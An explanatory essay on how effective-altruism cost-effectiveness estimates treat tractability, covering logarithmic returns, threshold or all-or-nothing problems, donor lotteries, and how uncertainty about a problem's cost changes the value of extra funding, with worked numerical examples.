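# Deadlines, thresholds and all-or-nothing payoffs in estimates of how tractable a problem is

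## What "fraction solved per doubling" measures

Tractability measures how much progress further effort on a problem would bring. Foundations and people choosing a career compare problems that have little in common by looking at each problem's tractability, its size, and how much others already spend on it. They want to know where one more dollar or year of work would do the most good.

*Strategic Cause Selection*, by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (2025), compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths but attracts roughly 100 times as much research funding (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million), so tuberculosis research gets about a twelfth as much money per death. This is only a hint that an extra dollar would go further on tuberculosis, even though cancer kills more people. If tuberculosis researchers had run out of promising things to try,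 the extra dollar would buy nothing.

### The three-factor formula

The usual way to organise the comparison is to split "good done per extra dollar" into importance, tractability and neglectedness, often shortened to ITN. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, a reference page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, writes the three out in units:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
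- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is good done per extra dollar.

Holden Karnofsky developed the scheme around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a project that later became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs* (GiveWell, 2013) described a search for causes that combined humanitarian significance, tractability and "room for more philanthropy", all judged without numbers.

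The numbers came from *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014) by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted to know what an extra dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is, and had not set out to formalise the three factors. His model gave kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total invested so far, and k is a constant. B matches importance and 1/z matches neglectedness, so k matches tractability, which had been the hardest factor to express as a number.

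The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used to score tractability, which it calls solvability, qualitatively, according to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* instead defines it as the fraction of the remaining problem that one would expect to solve by doubling the direct effort on it, with a scale from 0.01% to 100%. This per-doubling tractability can be an expected fraction solved or an added chance of solving the whole problem, so a 10% chance of solving everything scores the same as a certain 10% reduction.

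### Logarithmic returns

Suppose this figure is the same wherever one starts. Write R for cumulative effort (all the work or money put into the problem so far), S(R) for the fraction solved by then, and t for per-doubling tractability. Then S(2R) = S(R) + t, S(4R) = S(R) + 2t, and so on. If progress within each doubling is just as regular, so that a 10% increase in effort also buys the same amount from any starting point, the curve has to be a logarithm:

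S(R) = S(R₀) + t × log₂(R / R₀)

Suppose each doubling of total effort, starting from R₀, solves the same fraction t of a problem. This pattern is called logarithmic returns. When total effort reaches R, the slope of the curve is t / (R × ln 2), or about 1.44 × t / R, so the value of one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total already spent.

Suppose a problem has a per-doubling tractability of 10%, and people have spent 100 units of effort on it so far and add 20 more each year.

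| Cumulative effort | Units needed for the next doubling | Years needed at 20 units a year | Progress from one extra unit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.144 |
| 200 | 200 | 10 | 0.072 |
| 400 | 400 | 20 | 0.036 |
| 800 | 800 | 40 | 0.018 |

Every row buys the same ten points. To put money on it, let a unit be $1 million and a complete solution be worth $1 billion. The next million then does about $1.44 million of good when the total stands at 100 units, and only $0.18 million when it stands at 800. A funder who wants at least a dollar of good per dollar should stop at about 144 units, with the problem some five points closer to solved than at the start. (Multiplying the three factors across the whole first doubling gives exactly $1 million of good per million. That is the average over those 100 units: the early ones earn more and the late ones less.)

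"Doubling" is ambiguous. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness by annual spending, while Cotton-Barratt's z is everything spent to date. In the example, doubling cumulative effort takes 100 extra units. Doubling the annual budget for one year takes 20, lifts the year-end total from 120 to 140, and adds 2.2 points. If funders keep the budget doubled for five years, the total reaches 300 instead of 200, which adds 5.8 points. So if a speaker says "10% per doubling" and means annual budgets, a listener who assumes cumulative effort can misjudge the effect of extra spending by a factor of several. Cotton-Barratt shows that if spending grows at a steady rate f, the total to date is roughly annual spending divided by f, so choosing one measure over the other only rescales the constant. With a flat budget or a sudden surge, the two aren't proportional, and the logarithm applies to cumulative effort.

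The logarithmic relationship also has to end once the problem is fully solved. At ten percentage points per doubling, a wholly unsolved problem is solved after ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original effort. The 80,000 Hours definition refers to the fraction of the *remaining* problem solved. If each doubling solves 10% of the remainder, 27% of the problem is solved after three doublings instead of 30%, and 65% after ten instead of 100%. The two measures give nearly the same result for the next doubling or two.

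### Many problems, or one

The case for logarithmic returns is strongest for a whole field. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers an area with many one-off problems, such as a research discipline or a programme of lobbying for related policy changes. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

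A toy example shows why the logarithm appears. Suppose a field has ten problems that each take about 1 unit of resources to solve, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100. Researchers who start with the easiest will have used 10 units after the first group, 110 after the second and 1,110 after the third. Each roughly tenfold increase in total resources solves ten more problems, and since benefit is unrelated to difficulty, it does about the same amount of good.

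The result does not depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, where they work on every problem in parallel. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the return on the next unit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 for a logarithm. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9. The factors fall short of 2 because, as problems are solved, effort concentrates on the ones left. He suspects this is mostly an artefact, since work in a real field tends to open up new questions, but he grants that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

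There is some empirical support for logarithmic returns. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in unit costs as an industry's total output grows) and the historical record of research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a similar law for science, in which knowledge grows as the logarithm of the available information, so exponential growth in information yields only linear growth in knowledge (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nicholas Rescher*). All of this comes from areas with many successes to count, so it is much weaker evidence about a problem that has a single solution.

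*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models a problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D, and not at all before. The true curve of progress against spending is flat except for a single step at D. Returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because Cotton-Barratt spreads belief about D evenly over many doublings. So the same "10% per doubling" can describe a field in which the next doubling will answer about ten of a hundred questions, or a single problem that the next doubling has a 10% chance of solving, with no visible progress otherwise.

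### How much tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, there is a limit to how much two problems can plausibly differ in tractability. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, takes as a baseline a 10% chance of solving the problem with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for an expected 10% of the solution. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that. For example, Kwa estimates that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity could have far more than a 10% chance of founding a Mars colony. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected. Most problems should therefore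 fall within a hundredfold range, from ten times less tractable than the baseline to ten times more.

Suppose one cause is 300 times larger than another, and someone replies that it might also be 100 times less tractable. On Kwa's argument, that is a strong claim, even though it sounds cautious, because it puts the two causes at opposite ends of the range of tractability.

Cotton-Barratt had reached a compatible conclusion in 2014. In his model, tractability depends on the amount of work still needed only through a logarithm. If someone gives a problem an even chance of being solved within 100 times the effort so far, its tractability is about 7.5% per doubling. If the range is a million times the effort so far, the figure is still 2.5%, so a 10,000-fold disagreement about difficulty changes the estimate only by a factor of three.

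Kwa allows for exceptions. Some problems have roughly linear returns. For example, clearing rubbish from a backyard costs about the same per load however many loads have already gone, so it makes more sense to estimate progress per dollar directly. Other problems have diminishing returns that follow a different curve. A problem may also be impossible in theory, as teleportation may be, or nobody may have a plan of attack, which was the mathematician Richard Hamming's explanation for why Bell Labs never worked on time travel or antigravity. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a critique of such back-of-the-envelope estimates, adds broad and speculative problems as doubtful cases, since doubling investment may solve no appreciable part of them.

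The lower bound is the weaker half of the argument, and readers of Kwa's post challenged it. One exchange was about whether a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. One side thought so, absent strong evidence that the problem is hard, because the student might find a trick. The other thought that a student who has tried every tool they know, and cannot learn new ones, could reasonably estimate a chance below 1%. Their disagreement was about how much to infer from past failure, and they did not resolve it. Another reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and found no organisations working on it, in which case doubling a budget of almost nothing means little because there is nobody to receive the money.

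The range also depends on how people define a problem. They tend to count only the part that remains, which makes progress look larger as a percentage. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, for example, but hardly anyone describes global undernourishment as 90% solved. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that this doesn't distort the final product, because each percentage point of a smaller problem is worth less, and the two effects cancel. But it does make a tractability figure hard to interpret by itself.

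### What the number takes for granted

Using a single per-doubling figure to summarize a problem assumes that progress is divisible. This holds in a field of many questions, where a funder who pays for a tenth of the answers gets roughly a tenth of the benefit. But a single proof or treaty may give no benefit until it is complete. In that case, the figure is an average of possible outcomes, none of which will match it.

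The formula also has no term for time. In the running example, ten points that take five years count the same as ten points that take forty. Cotton-Barratt's version accounts for speed, since B is the gain from having the solution a year sooner. But his simplified model gives that gain the same present value in every year, so it can't represent a solution that becomes worthless after a certain date.

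Finally, the next doubling has to resemble the last. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Kwa's post, called the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting point for someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure, and gave COVID-19 vaccines as a case where people knew a good deal. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would give an appreciable chance of success, but going from $1 million to $2 million obviously would not, because no such sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. Kwa agreed that tractability can vary dramatically once people know roughly where the threshold lies. Tractability can also change with circumstances. Coefficient Giving now puts somewhat less weight on it than in its early years, having found that a cause that looks intractable in year two may look tractable by year five.

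## Problems whose value comes all at once

Some problems yield little or no value until the total effort put into them crosses a threshold, and then yield nearly all of their value. These are all-or-nothing problems. More broadly, returns are lumpy when they arrive in one or a few large steps.

The standard example is a bridge. In *Slices and Lumps*, Fennell (2019) imagines a chasm 1,000 yards wide and a bridge that comes in 100-yard segments. The first nine segments are useless for crossing, the tenth provides all the value, and an eleventh would add nothing.

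An S-shaped curve resembles a step. Progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, as when a campaign needs a critical mass of supporters but not all of them. Fennell calls steep S-curves lumpy too. Distinguishing them from true steps helps when estimating tractability, because every extra unit on an S-curve achieves something and observers can see progress accelerate, while below a step's threshold there may be no visible progress.

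Returns also look smooth when they come in many small steps. A household buys a whole car or none, but one car more or less hardly matters to the manufacturer. So whether returns count as lumpy depends on how large the steps are compared with the budget.

### A threshold at 500 units

Take the problem with 100 units of effort spent so far, and suppose everyone knows that its threshold is 500. The table compares what a doubling of cumulative effort achieves, in percentage points, under three patterns of returns. (The S-curve is R⁴ / (R⁴ + 500⁴), which reaches the halfway point at 500 units.)

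| Doubling | Logarithmic, 10% per doubling | S-shaped | Threshold at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 to 400 | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| 300 to 600 | 10 | 56 | 100 |
| 600 to 1,200 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

With the threshold, a doubling solves the whole problem if it starts between 250 and 500 units, and none of it otherwise. Getting from 100 to 500 units takes 2.3 doublings, so the average is 43% of the problem per doubling, although no single doubling solves 43% of it.

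The advice to funders changes as well. Let a unit again cost $1 million and a solution be worth $1 billion. With logarithmic returns, a funder who wanted at least a dollar of good per dollar stopped at about 144 units. With the threshold, the missing 400 units cost $400 million and buy $1 billion of good, so the funder should pay for all of them or none. Someone with $300 million, and no prospect of others adding the rest, should spend it elsewhere. (This assumes that the usual 20 units a year have stopped. If they continue, the total reaches 500 in twenty years anyway, and extra money only brings the date forward.)

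Past results are a poor guide to what more funding would achieve on these problems. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for what they call "myopic marginalism", the habit of predicting the next dollar's return from the last dollar's. In the example, an evaluator at 400 units would find that the last 300 had achieved nothing and might advise against another 100, even though those 100 would do ten dollars of good per dollar.

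This is easy to correct when people know where the threshold is. A water treatment plant, one of Côté and Steuwer's examples, provides no clean water until someone has covered its fixed costs, and after that each day of operation provides about the same amount. Social norms that persist because everyone expects everyone else to follow them are harder. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up, but nobody could have known beforehand how large that minority had to be.

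### Cash transfers, railways and Fermat's last theorem

In *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Fin Moorhouse (2024) separates problems by whether partial progress has value and by how well people know the resources needed to solve them.

- **Cash transfers to people in extreme poverty.** As long as many people are still poor, the next 1% of progress is worth about as much as the previous 1%, even if nothing follows it.
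- **A railway.** If the builders are going to run out of money before the end, the next 1% of track is worth nothing. But they know roughly what the whole line will cost, say within a factor of two or three.
- **Fermat's last theorem, as it looked to Fermat.** Ninety-nine of the hundred steps in a proof are worth far less than all hundred, unless somebody else finds the last one. And nobody could tell whether the proof would take six months or, as it turned out, more than three centuries.

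The railway example has a known threshold of 500, but many of the problems people want to compare are more like Fermat's theorem. Moorhouse mentions policy campaigns and AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which people often treat as either solved or not.

### Which factor is zero

The three-factor formula measures both importance and tractability by the percentage of the problem solved, so for an all-or-nothing problem both factors depend on what "solved" means. Moorhouse considers two ways to measure it.

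One is the share of the achievable value that people have gained so far. The other is the share of the work they have done, on a logarithmic scale. In the example, counting from 100 units, these come apart completely:

| Extra effort | Share of the value gained | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0% | 43% |
| 200 to 400 | 0% | 43% |
| 400 to 500 | 100% | 14% |

If "solved" refers to value, each percentage point is always worth $10 million, but tractability is zero except at the margin where the total reaches 500. If "solved" refers to work, tractability is a steady 43% per doubling, but importance is zero until the final step. Under either definition, the product is correctly zero for the first hundred units, which do no good, because one of the factors is zero.

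An estimate can easily go wrong by mixing the two, taking importance from the value of a full solution ($10 million per point) and tractability from how fast the work is going (43 points per doubling). Multiplying these figures gives $430 million of good for the first doubling, which actually does none. Moorhouse does not think the formula is wrong, since it holds by definition, but "tractability" and "importance" no longer mean what people would expect. He suggests estimating directly what a solution is worth and how likely the extra effort is to make the difference.

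### Averages that cannot be multiplied

People are usually unsure about all three factors, and a common shortcut is to estimate the average of each and multiply. Moorhouse uses a puzzle in a box to show how this can fail. A mastermind has two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but a solver has at most a 0.1% chance of solving it within an hour. The other pays $1, and the solver has about a 99% chance of solving it. The mastermind tosses a coin to decide which puzzle to put in the box, then offers it to someone who can't see which it is. How much is an hour's work on it worth?

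The shortcut multiplies the average reward for a solution, $500.50, by the average chance of finding one, about 50%, to get about $248. But the hard puzzle contributes half of 0.1% of $1,000, or 50 cents, and the easy one contributes half of 99% of $1, or 49.5 cents. The hour is therefore worth just under a dollar, and the shortcut overstates its value by a factor of about 250.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the reward is high exactly when the chance is low, so the covariance is about −$247 and cancels nearly the whole estimate.

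The error can also go the other way. Suppose the threshold in the running example is equally likely to be 200 units or 10,000, and "solved" refers to work done. If it is 200, the next doubling completes all the work, and each percentage point is worth $10 million. If it is 10,000, the next doubling completes 15% of the work, and those points are worth nothing. Multiplying the averages (57.5 points at $5 million each) gives $288 million. The true expected value is $500 million, because there is an even chance of gaining $1 billion or nothing.

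### Pooling, concentrating and gambling

Up to a threshold, returns are convex, meaning that later units of funding achieve more than earlier ones, so it makes sense to concentrate money on one problem. If two problems are each 400 units short and a funder has 400, giving it all to one problem solves that problem, while an even split solves neither. Spreading money over several problems makes sense when returns diminish, because the first units then do the most good in each.

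Small donors also have to coordinate. Eight donors with 50 units each can finish one of the two problems if they all pick the same one, but achieve nothing if they split four and four. Each may reasonably hold back until the others commit. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *Critical Mass Theory*, conclude that such start-up costs are a severe obstacle to collective action, and that contracts or conventions are the most suitable remedy. One such contract is a pledge that binds donors only if the total pledged reaches a target.

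A donor who can't find partners could gamble instead. Giving $50 million directly to a problem that needs $400 million achieves nothing. A fair bet that turns $50 million into $400 million one time in eight gives a 12.5% chance of solving the problem. If solving it is worth $1 billion, the bet is worth $125 million on average. Carl Shulman (2014), in *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, proposed that small donors use casinos or, more cheaply, financial markets for this purpose.

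*Donor lotteries* (Shulman, 2016) then described a version with lower costs. A donor pays $1,000 into a larger donor's charitable fund for a 1% chance of deciding where about $100,000 goes. On average, each entrant directs about as much money as before. The gain is that a winner can do things that need a large sum, such as spending weeks on research that would be absurd for $1,000, or paying for a new organisation that has a minimum size. Eighteen people put a total of $45,650 into the first draw, in January 2017, and the winner had given $5,050. *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) announced a pot of $200,000, which drew $108,577.65 from 21 donors. Giving What We Can has since listed the lottery among the projects it plans to wind down or hand over, in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives*.

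The case for gambling weakens a good deal when nobody knows the cost. Suppose the missing amount is equally likely to be 50, 100, 200 or 400 units. The first 50 units now buy a 25% chance of success, and so do the next 50, but the third 25% costs 100 units and the fourth costs 200. Expected returns are diminishing again, although the problem itself is as all-or-nothing as before. The donor with 50 units has a 25% chance by giving directly and only 12.5% by taking the bet. (The wider the range of possible thresholds, Moorhouse adds, the less likely any given contribution is to be decisive.)

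This objection applies less to donor lotteries than to casino bets on a single problem, because lotteries are justified mainly by the fixed amount of research a donor has to do, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Shulman still advises against them for someone who would give $10,000 to a group with a budget of $50,000, since the group would probably prefer that to a 10% chance of $100,000. Tomasik (2013) likewise expects diminishing returns at small start-up charities and recommends that their donors diversify. Very large funders, on the other hand, have more to lose from a controversial grant and spend less time on each dollar. In *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, Shulman puts the best size for a donor between $100,000 and $100 million. He adds that small donors can simply delegate to a funder they trust, for example by covering part of a grant that the funder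 would otherwise have paid for.

Some evidence suggests that charities in general don't have increasing returns. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied 567 unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, which averaged $8.4 million, about a year's revenue for the recipients. Compared with similar organisations that got no gift, recipients passed on 26% of their new spending as grants, and grants rose as a share of their budgets. Walsh argues that recipients would have kept the money for their own programmes if those had increasing returns. Her conclusion depends on a model in which organisations mainly try to do as much good as possible. The study also covers charities that were already operating, so it provides little evidence about new organisations or unsolved research problems.

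### How much partial value is too much

Few problems fit the definition perfectly. Even bridges vary in quality, as Fennell notes. Elections have partial outcomes too, since a landslide may give the winner more power than a narrow victory, and a near miss can encourage the losers to try again. A weaker law may bring part of the benefit of a stronger one. Fermat's Last Theorem also had partial results, such as Ernst Kummer's proof for a large class of exponents around 1850.

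Even a little partial value makes a difference to small donors. Suppose 20% of the $1 billion accrues gradually on the way to 500 units, in proportion to the share of the work done, and 80% arrives at the threshold. Going from 100 to 200 units then does $86 million of good for $100 million, instead of none, so a donor who can't reach the threshold no longer wastes the whole donation. But going from 300 to 600 does about $863 million of good, ten times as much, so a single figure for the value of a doubling would still be badly misleading.

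If half the value accrues gradually, the two doublings are worth $215 million and $659 million. These differ by only a factor of three, so a single figure may be good enough for a rough comparison between causes.

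## How uncertainty about the threshold smooths the expected payoff

For most all-or-nothing problems, nobody knows how much effort the solution will take. Success will still come in a single step, but someone planning ahead has to average over all the levels of effort at which that step might come. The expected payoff can therefore rise smoothly with effort.

### From a step to a curve

Write F(x) for the probability that the threshold lies at or below x units of cumulative effort. Raising the total from R to 2R solves the problem only if the threshold lies between those two amounts, so the doubling adds this much to the chance of success:

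value of a doubling from R = F(2R) − F(R)

This is per-doubling tractability for a single problem, and it depends entirely on the shape of F. If everyone knows that the threshold is 500, F jumps from 0 to 1 at 500, and a doubling is worth the full payoff if it crosses 500 and nothing otherwise.

For every doubling to be worth the same, F has to rise by the same amount each time x doubles. The distribution that does this is the log-uniform, which gives every doubling within a range the same probability. If the range runs from a to b, then F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), and

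F(2R) − F(R) = [ln(2R/a) − ln(R/a)] / ln(b/a) = ln 2 / ln(b/a)

R cancels out, so a step function gives logarithmic returns in expectation. The right-hand side is one divided by the number of doublings between a and b.

In the running example, people have spent 100 units without success. Suppose they believe that the threshold is log-uniform between 100 and 10,000 units. That range contains 6.64 doublings, so each doubling of total spending within it adds 15.1 percentage points to the probability of success, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

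Cotton-Barratt suggests the log-uniform as a rough approximation for problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but its cost is easy to estimate. His test is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. A belief that vague, if it is also fairly smooth, must be nearly flat on a logarithmic scale. The running example fails this test because each of its two tenfold ranges has a 50% chance. To pass, a log-uniform belief has to cover a range of at least 2,000 to one, so a doubling adds 9 percentage points or less to the chance of success. Kwa's baseline of 10% per doubling corresponds to a range of about a thousand to one.

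### What failure teaches

The figure of 15.1 points is the view from 100 units. Someone who has reached 1,000 units without success knows that the threshold is not below 1,000, and should rule out that part of the range and rescale the rest:

chance of success in the next doubling = [F(2R) − F(R)] / [1 − F(R)]

At 1,000 units this is 15.05 / 50, or 30.1%. The chance has doubled because half of the original range has gone.

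This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the doubling from 1,000 takes 1,000 units, or fifty years at 20 units a year, and the chance that any one extra unit solves the problem has fallen from 0.22% to 0.043%. If a unit costs $1 million and a solution is worth $1 billion, a funder who wants at least a dollar of expected good per dollar should stop at about 280 units, with a 22% chance of having solved the problem by then. When the threshold was known to be 500, the same funder should have paid for all 400 missing units.

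The rise from 15% to 30% comes entirely from the upper limit. If the threshold cannot exceed 10,000, then someone who has spent 5,000 units in vain is certain to succeed in the next doubling. Few people have grounds for such a sharp limit. The Pareto distribution does without one. After z units of failure, the probability that the threshold exceeds some larger amount x is

P(threshold > x) = (z/x)^α

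where α controls how quickly the probability falls off. The chance of success in the next doubling is then 1 − 2^(−α), which doesn't depend on z at all. Setting α to 0.235 matches the log-uniform at 100 units, after which the two models part:

| Effort so far, without success | Next doubling, log-uniform | Next doubling, Pareto | One extra unit, log-uniform | One extra unit, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
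| 100 | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| 400 | 21.5% | 15.1% | 0.078% | 0.059% |
| 1,000 | 30.1% | 15.1% | 0.043% | 0.024% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 15.1% | 0.029% | 0.005% |

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, proposed a Pareto distribution for the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board). One of their justifications is that someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should hold beliefs that have the same form whether time is measured in hours or centuries, which only a power law allows. Another starts from a constant but unknown chance of success per unit of effort. Each failure makes lower values of that chance more plausible, so the estimated chance per unit falls in proportion to 1/z, while the chance per doubling of effort stays constant. Laplace's rule of succession, the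 classic version of this calculation, starts by treating every possible value of the chance as equally likely, which corresponds to α = 1, or even odds of success in each doubling.

A Pareto distribution also places a lot of probability just ahead of the present total. The model therefore favours short-term strategies much more than a normal distribution with the same median would, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *New Paper*, its announcement of the work. Cotton-Barratt sees a difficulty here, because people may not know how hard fusion is but can see that another $100 today won't finish it. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a decision depends on how much the extra money changes the eventual outcome, and the stretch where success is visibly out of reach has little effect on that. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* handles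 the same difficulty by adjusting the forecast. Its model updates on the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020, given the years, researchers and computing power that had gone into it, and can be extended to a belief such as "not in the next six years, but after that we don't know".

Forecasters can easily forget to update on the failures so far. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, estimated that mathematicians settle about 1% of open conjectures a year. From this they put the chance of a solution to the P versus NP problem by 2024 at 41%. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) A rate of 1% a year does give 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But 41 of those years had already passed without a proof by 2012, and the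 same rate gives only 11% for the remaining twelve.

### Evidence from mathematics

Few real problems are closer to pure all-or-nothing than mathematical conjectures, so they are a natural place to look for the shape of F. Hisano and Sornette took 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. A constant rate of 1% a year fitted the waiting times to being settled reasonably well.

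Kwa cites this pattern in support of logarithmic returns. If a steady fraction of conjectures is settled each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative effort settles a similar fraction. That fraction depends on the growth rate. If effort grows by 2% a year, roughly in line with world population in the study, the cumulative total doubles every 35 years, and settling 1% of open conjectures a year means settling 29% per doubling. If effort grows by 4% a year, the total doubles every 17 years and each doubling settles 16%. Strictly, a constant yearly chance of settling each open conjecture produces the Pareto pattern rather than logarithmic returns, with α at 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

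The data are weak evidence, though. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions, including the lognormal, and found no significant difference in fit. Their list probably leaves out many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, since a conjecture tends to become famous by resisting attempts to solve it. That would make conjectures in general look harder than they are.

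More recent data from AI make the effort per problem much clearer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each of five AI models $300 per problem to attempt 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 out of roughly 4,000 open problems, and that 63% of these results were full solutions. That is a full solution for about 6% of the problems. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

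Each of these rates is a single point on F. The value of doubling the budget is the difference between two points, the success rates at $300 and $600, and *FrontierMath Erdős* leaves measuring the second to future work. A threshold in dollars also depends on the tool. The same $300 produced no successes with four of the five models, so a better model can lower the threshold.

This makes it hard to learn much from a single famous success. Kwa's 2022 examples of what 1,000 times the resources might well achieve included a Mars colony and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the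 company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof supports Kwa's view that very hard problems are rarely hopeless. But we don't know how many doublings of effort separated 2022 from 2026, because there is no agreed way to convert a model's work into a mathematician's.

### When people have a rough idea of the cost

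A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to each doubling of the threshold within its range, and none to thresholds outside it. Many people instead have a best guess and think thresholds further from it are less likely. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the threshold follows a bell curve.

If a belief about the threshold is lognormal, with a median of 1,000 units and a spread (one standard deviation on the log scale) of a factor of ten, there is about a two-in-three chance that the threshold lies between 100 and 10,000 units. With a fifth of that spread on the log scale, the two-in-three range narrows to about 630 to 1,580. The table gives the value of various doublings in percentage points, before any update on failure.

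| Doubling | Log-uniform, 100 to 10,000 | Lognormal, wide | Lognormal, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 0.02 |
| 200 to 400 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 400 to 800 | 15.1 | 11.6 | 29.1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 43.4 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 0.02 |

With the wide belief, each doubling between 100 and 10,000 adds between 8 and 12 points, so someone who used "10% per doubling" would be off by about a fifth at most. With the narrow belief, a single figure is useless because the first doubling adds practically nothing and the one from 1,000 adds 43 points, much as on the S-curve in the previous section.

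Whether the usual tractability figure suits an all-or-nothing problem therefore depends mostly on how uncertain people are about the problem's cost. Better information can make the figure less suitable. If research narrows the belief from the wide version to the narrow one, the best guess of the cost is still 1,000, but someone deciding whether to fund the step from 100 to 200 should cut its value from 8.4 points to almost zero.

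Updating on failure raises all of these numbers. The wide belief implied a 16% chance that the first 100 units would be enough. Given that they weren't, doubling to 200 units has a 9.9% chance of success. If 1,000 units have failed, the next doubling has a 23.7% chance under the wide belief and an 87% chance under the narrow one.

### The error of using a point estimate

People sometimes argue for work on a large problem by saying that the world is not on course to solve it but one more push would be enough, so the push is worth nearly the whole value of the solution. Moorhouse objects that this treats a best guess about the problem's difficulty as knowledge. He worries about this particularly in AI alignment, since people have little idea how hard it is.

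His model starts with the effort s that everyone else will make. (He takes "solved" to mean solved in time, so a date enters only through the size of s.) If the threshold is log-uniform between a and b, an extra contribution e raises the chance of success by

ln((s + e)/s) / ln(b/a)

as long as both s and s + e lie within the range. The numerator measures how large the contribution is compared with what others are doing. The denominator is the width of the uncertainty, which is why a wider range makes a contribution less likely to be decisive.

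Suppose others will bring the total in the running example to 500 units, and a donor is considering another 100. The table shows the chance that the donation would bring the total up to the threshold, for two best guesses about the threshold. The ranges of possible thresholds start no lower than 100, because past failure rules out anything below that.

| How well people know the threshold | Best guess 550 | Best guess 2,000 |
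|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 100% | 0% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 13.2% (range 275 to 1,100) | 0% (range 1,000 to 4,000) |
| Within a factor of 10 | 4.5% (range 100 to 5,500) | 4.0% (range 200 to 20,000) |
| Within a factor of 100 | 2.9% (range 100 to 55,000) | 2.4% (range 100 to 200,000) |

In the middle column, treating the threshold of 550 as certain makes the $100 million contribution appear to produce $1 billion of good. If that guess is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the contribution produces $45 million of expected good, which is less than it costs. The solution would have to be worth about $2.2 billion for the contribution to break even. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, meaning that a donor should expect not to make the difference, but contribute anyway if the stakes are high enough to make a small chance worth the money.

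The right-hand column shows the opposite mistake, which Cotton-Barratt pointed out in reply to Moorhouse's post. If the best guess is that even the extra effort won't solve the problem, a point estimate gives the effort no value. Allowing that the problem may be easier than it looks raises the chance from zero to 4%. Moorhouse agreed that he should have mentioned this. Past a certain point, more uncertainty lowers the value here too, because it spreads the probability over thresholds far from 500.

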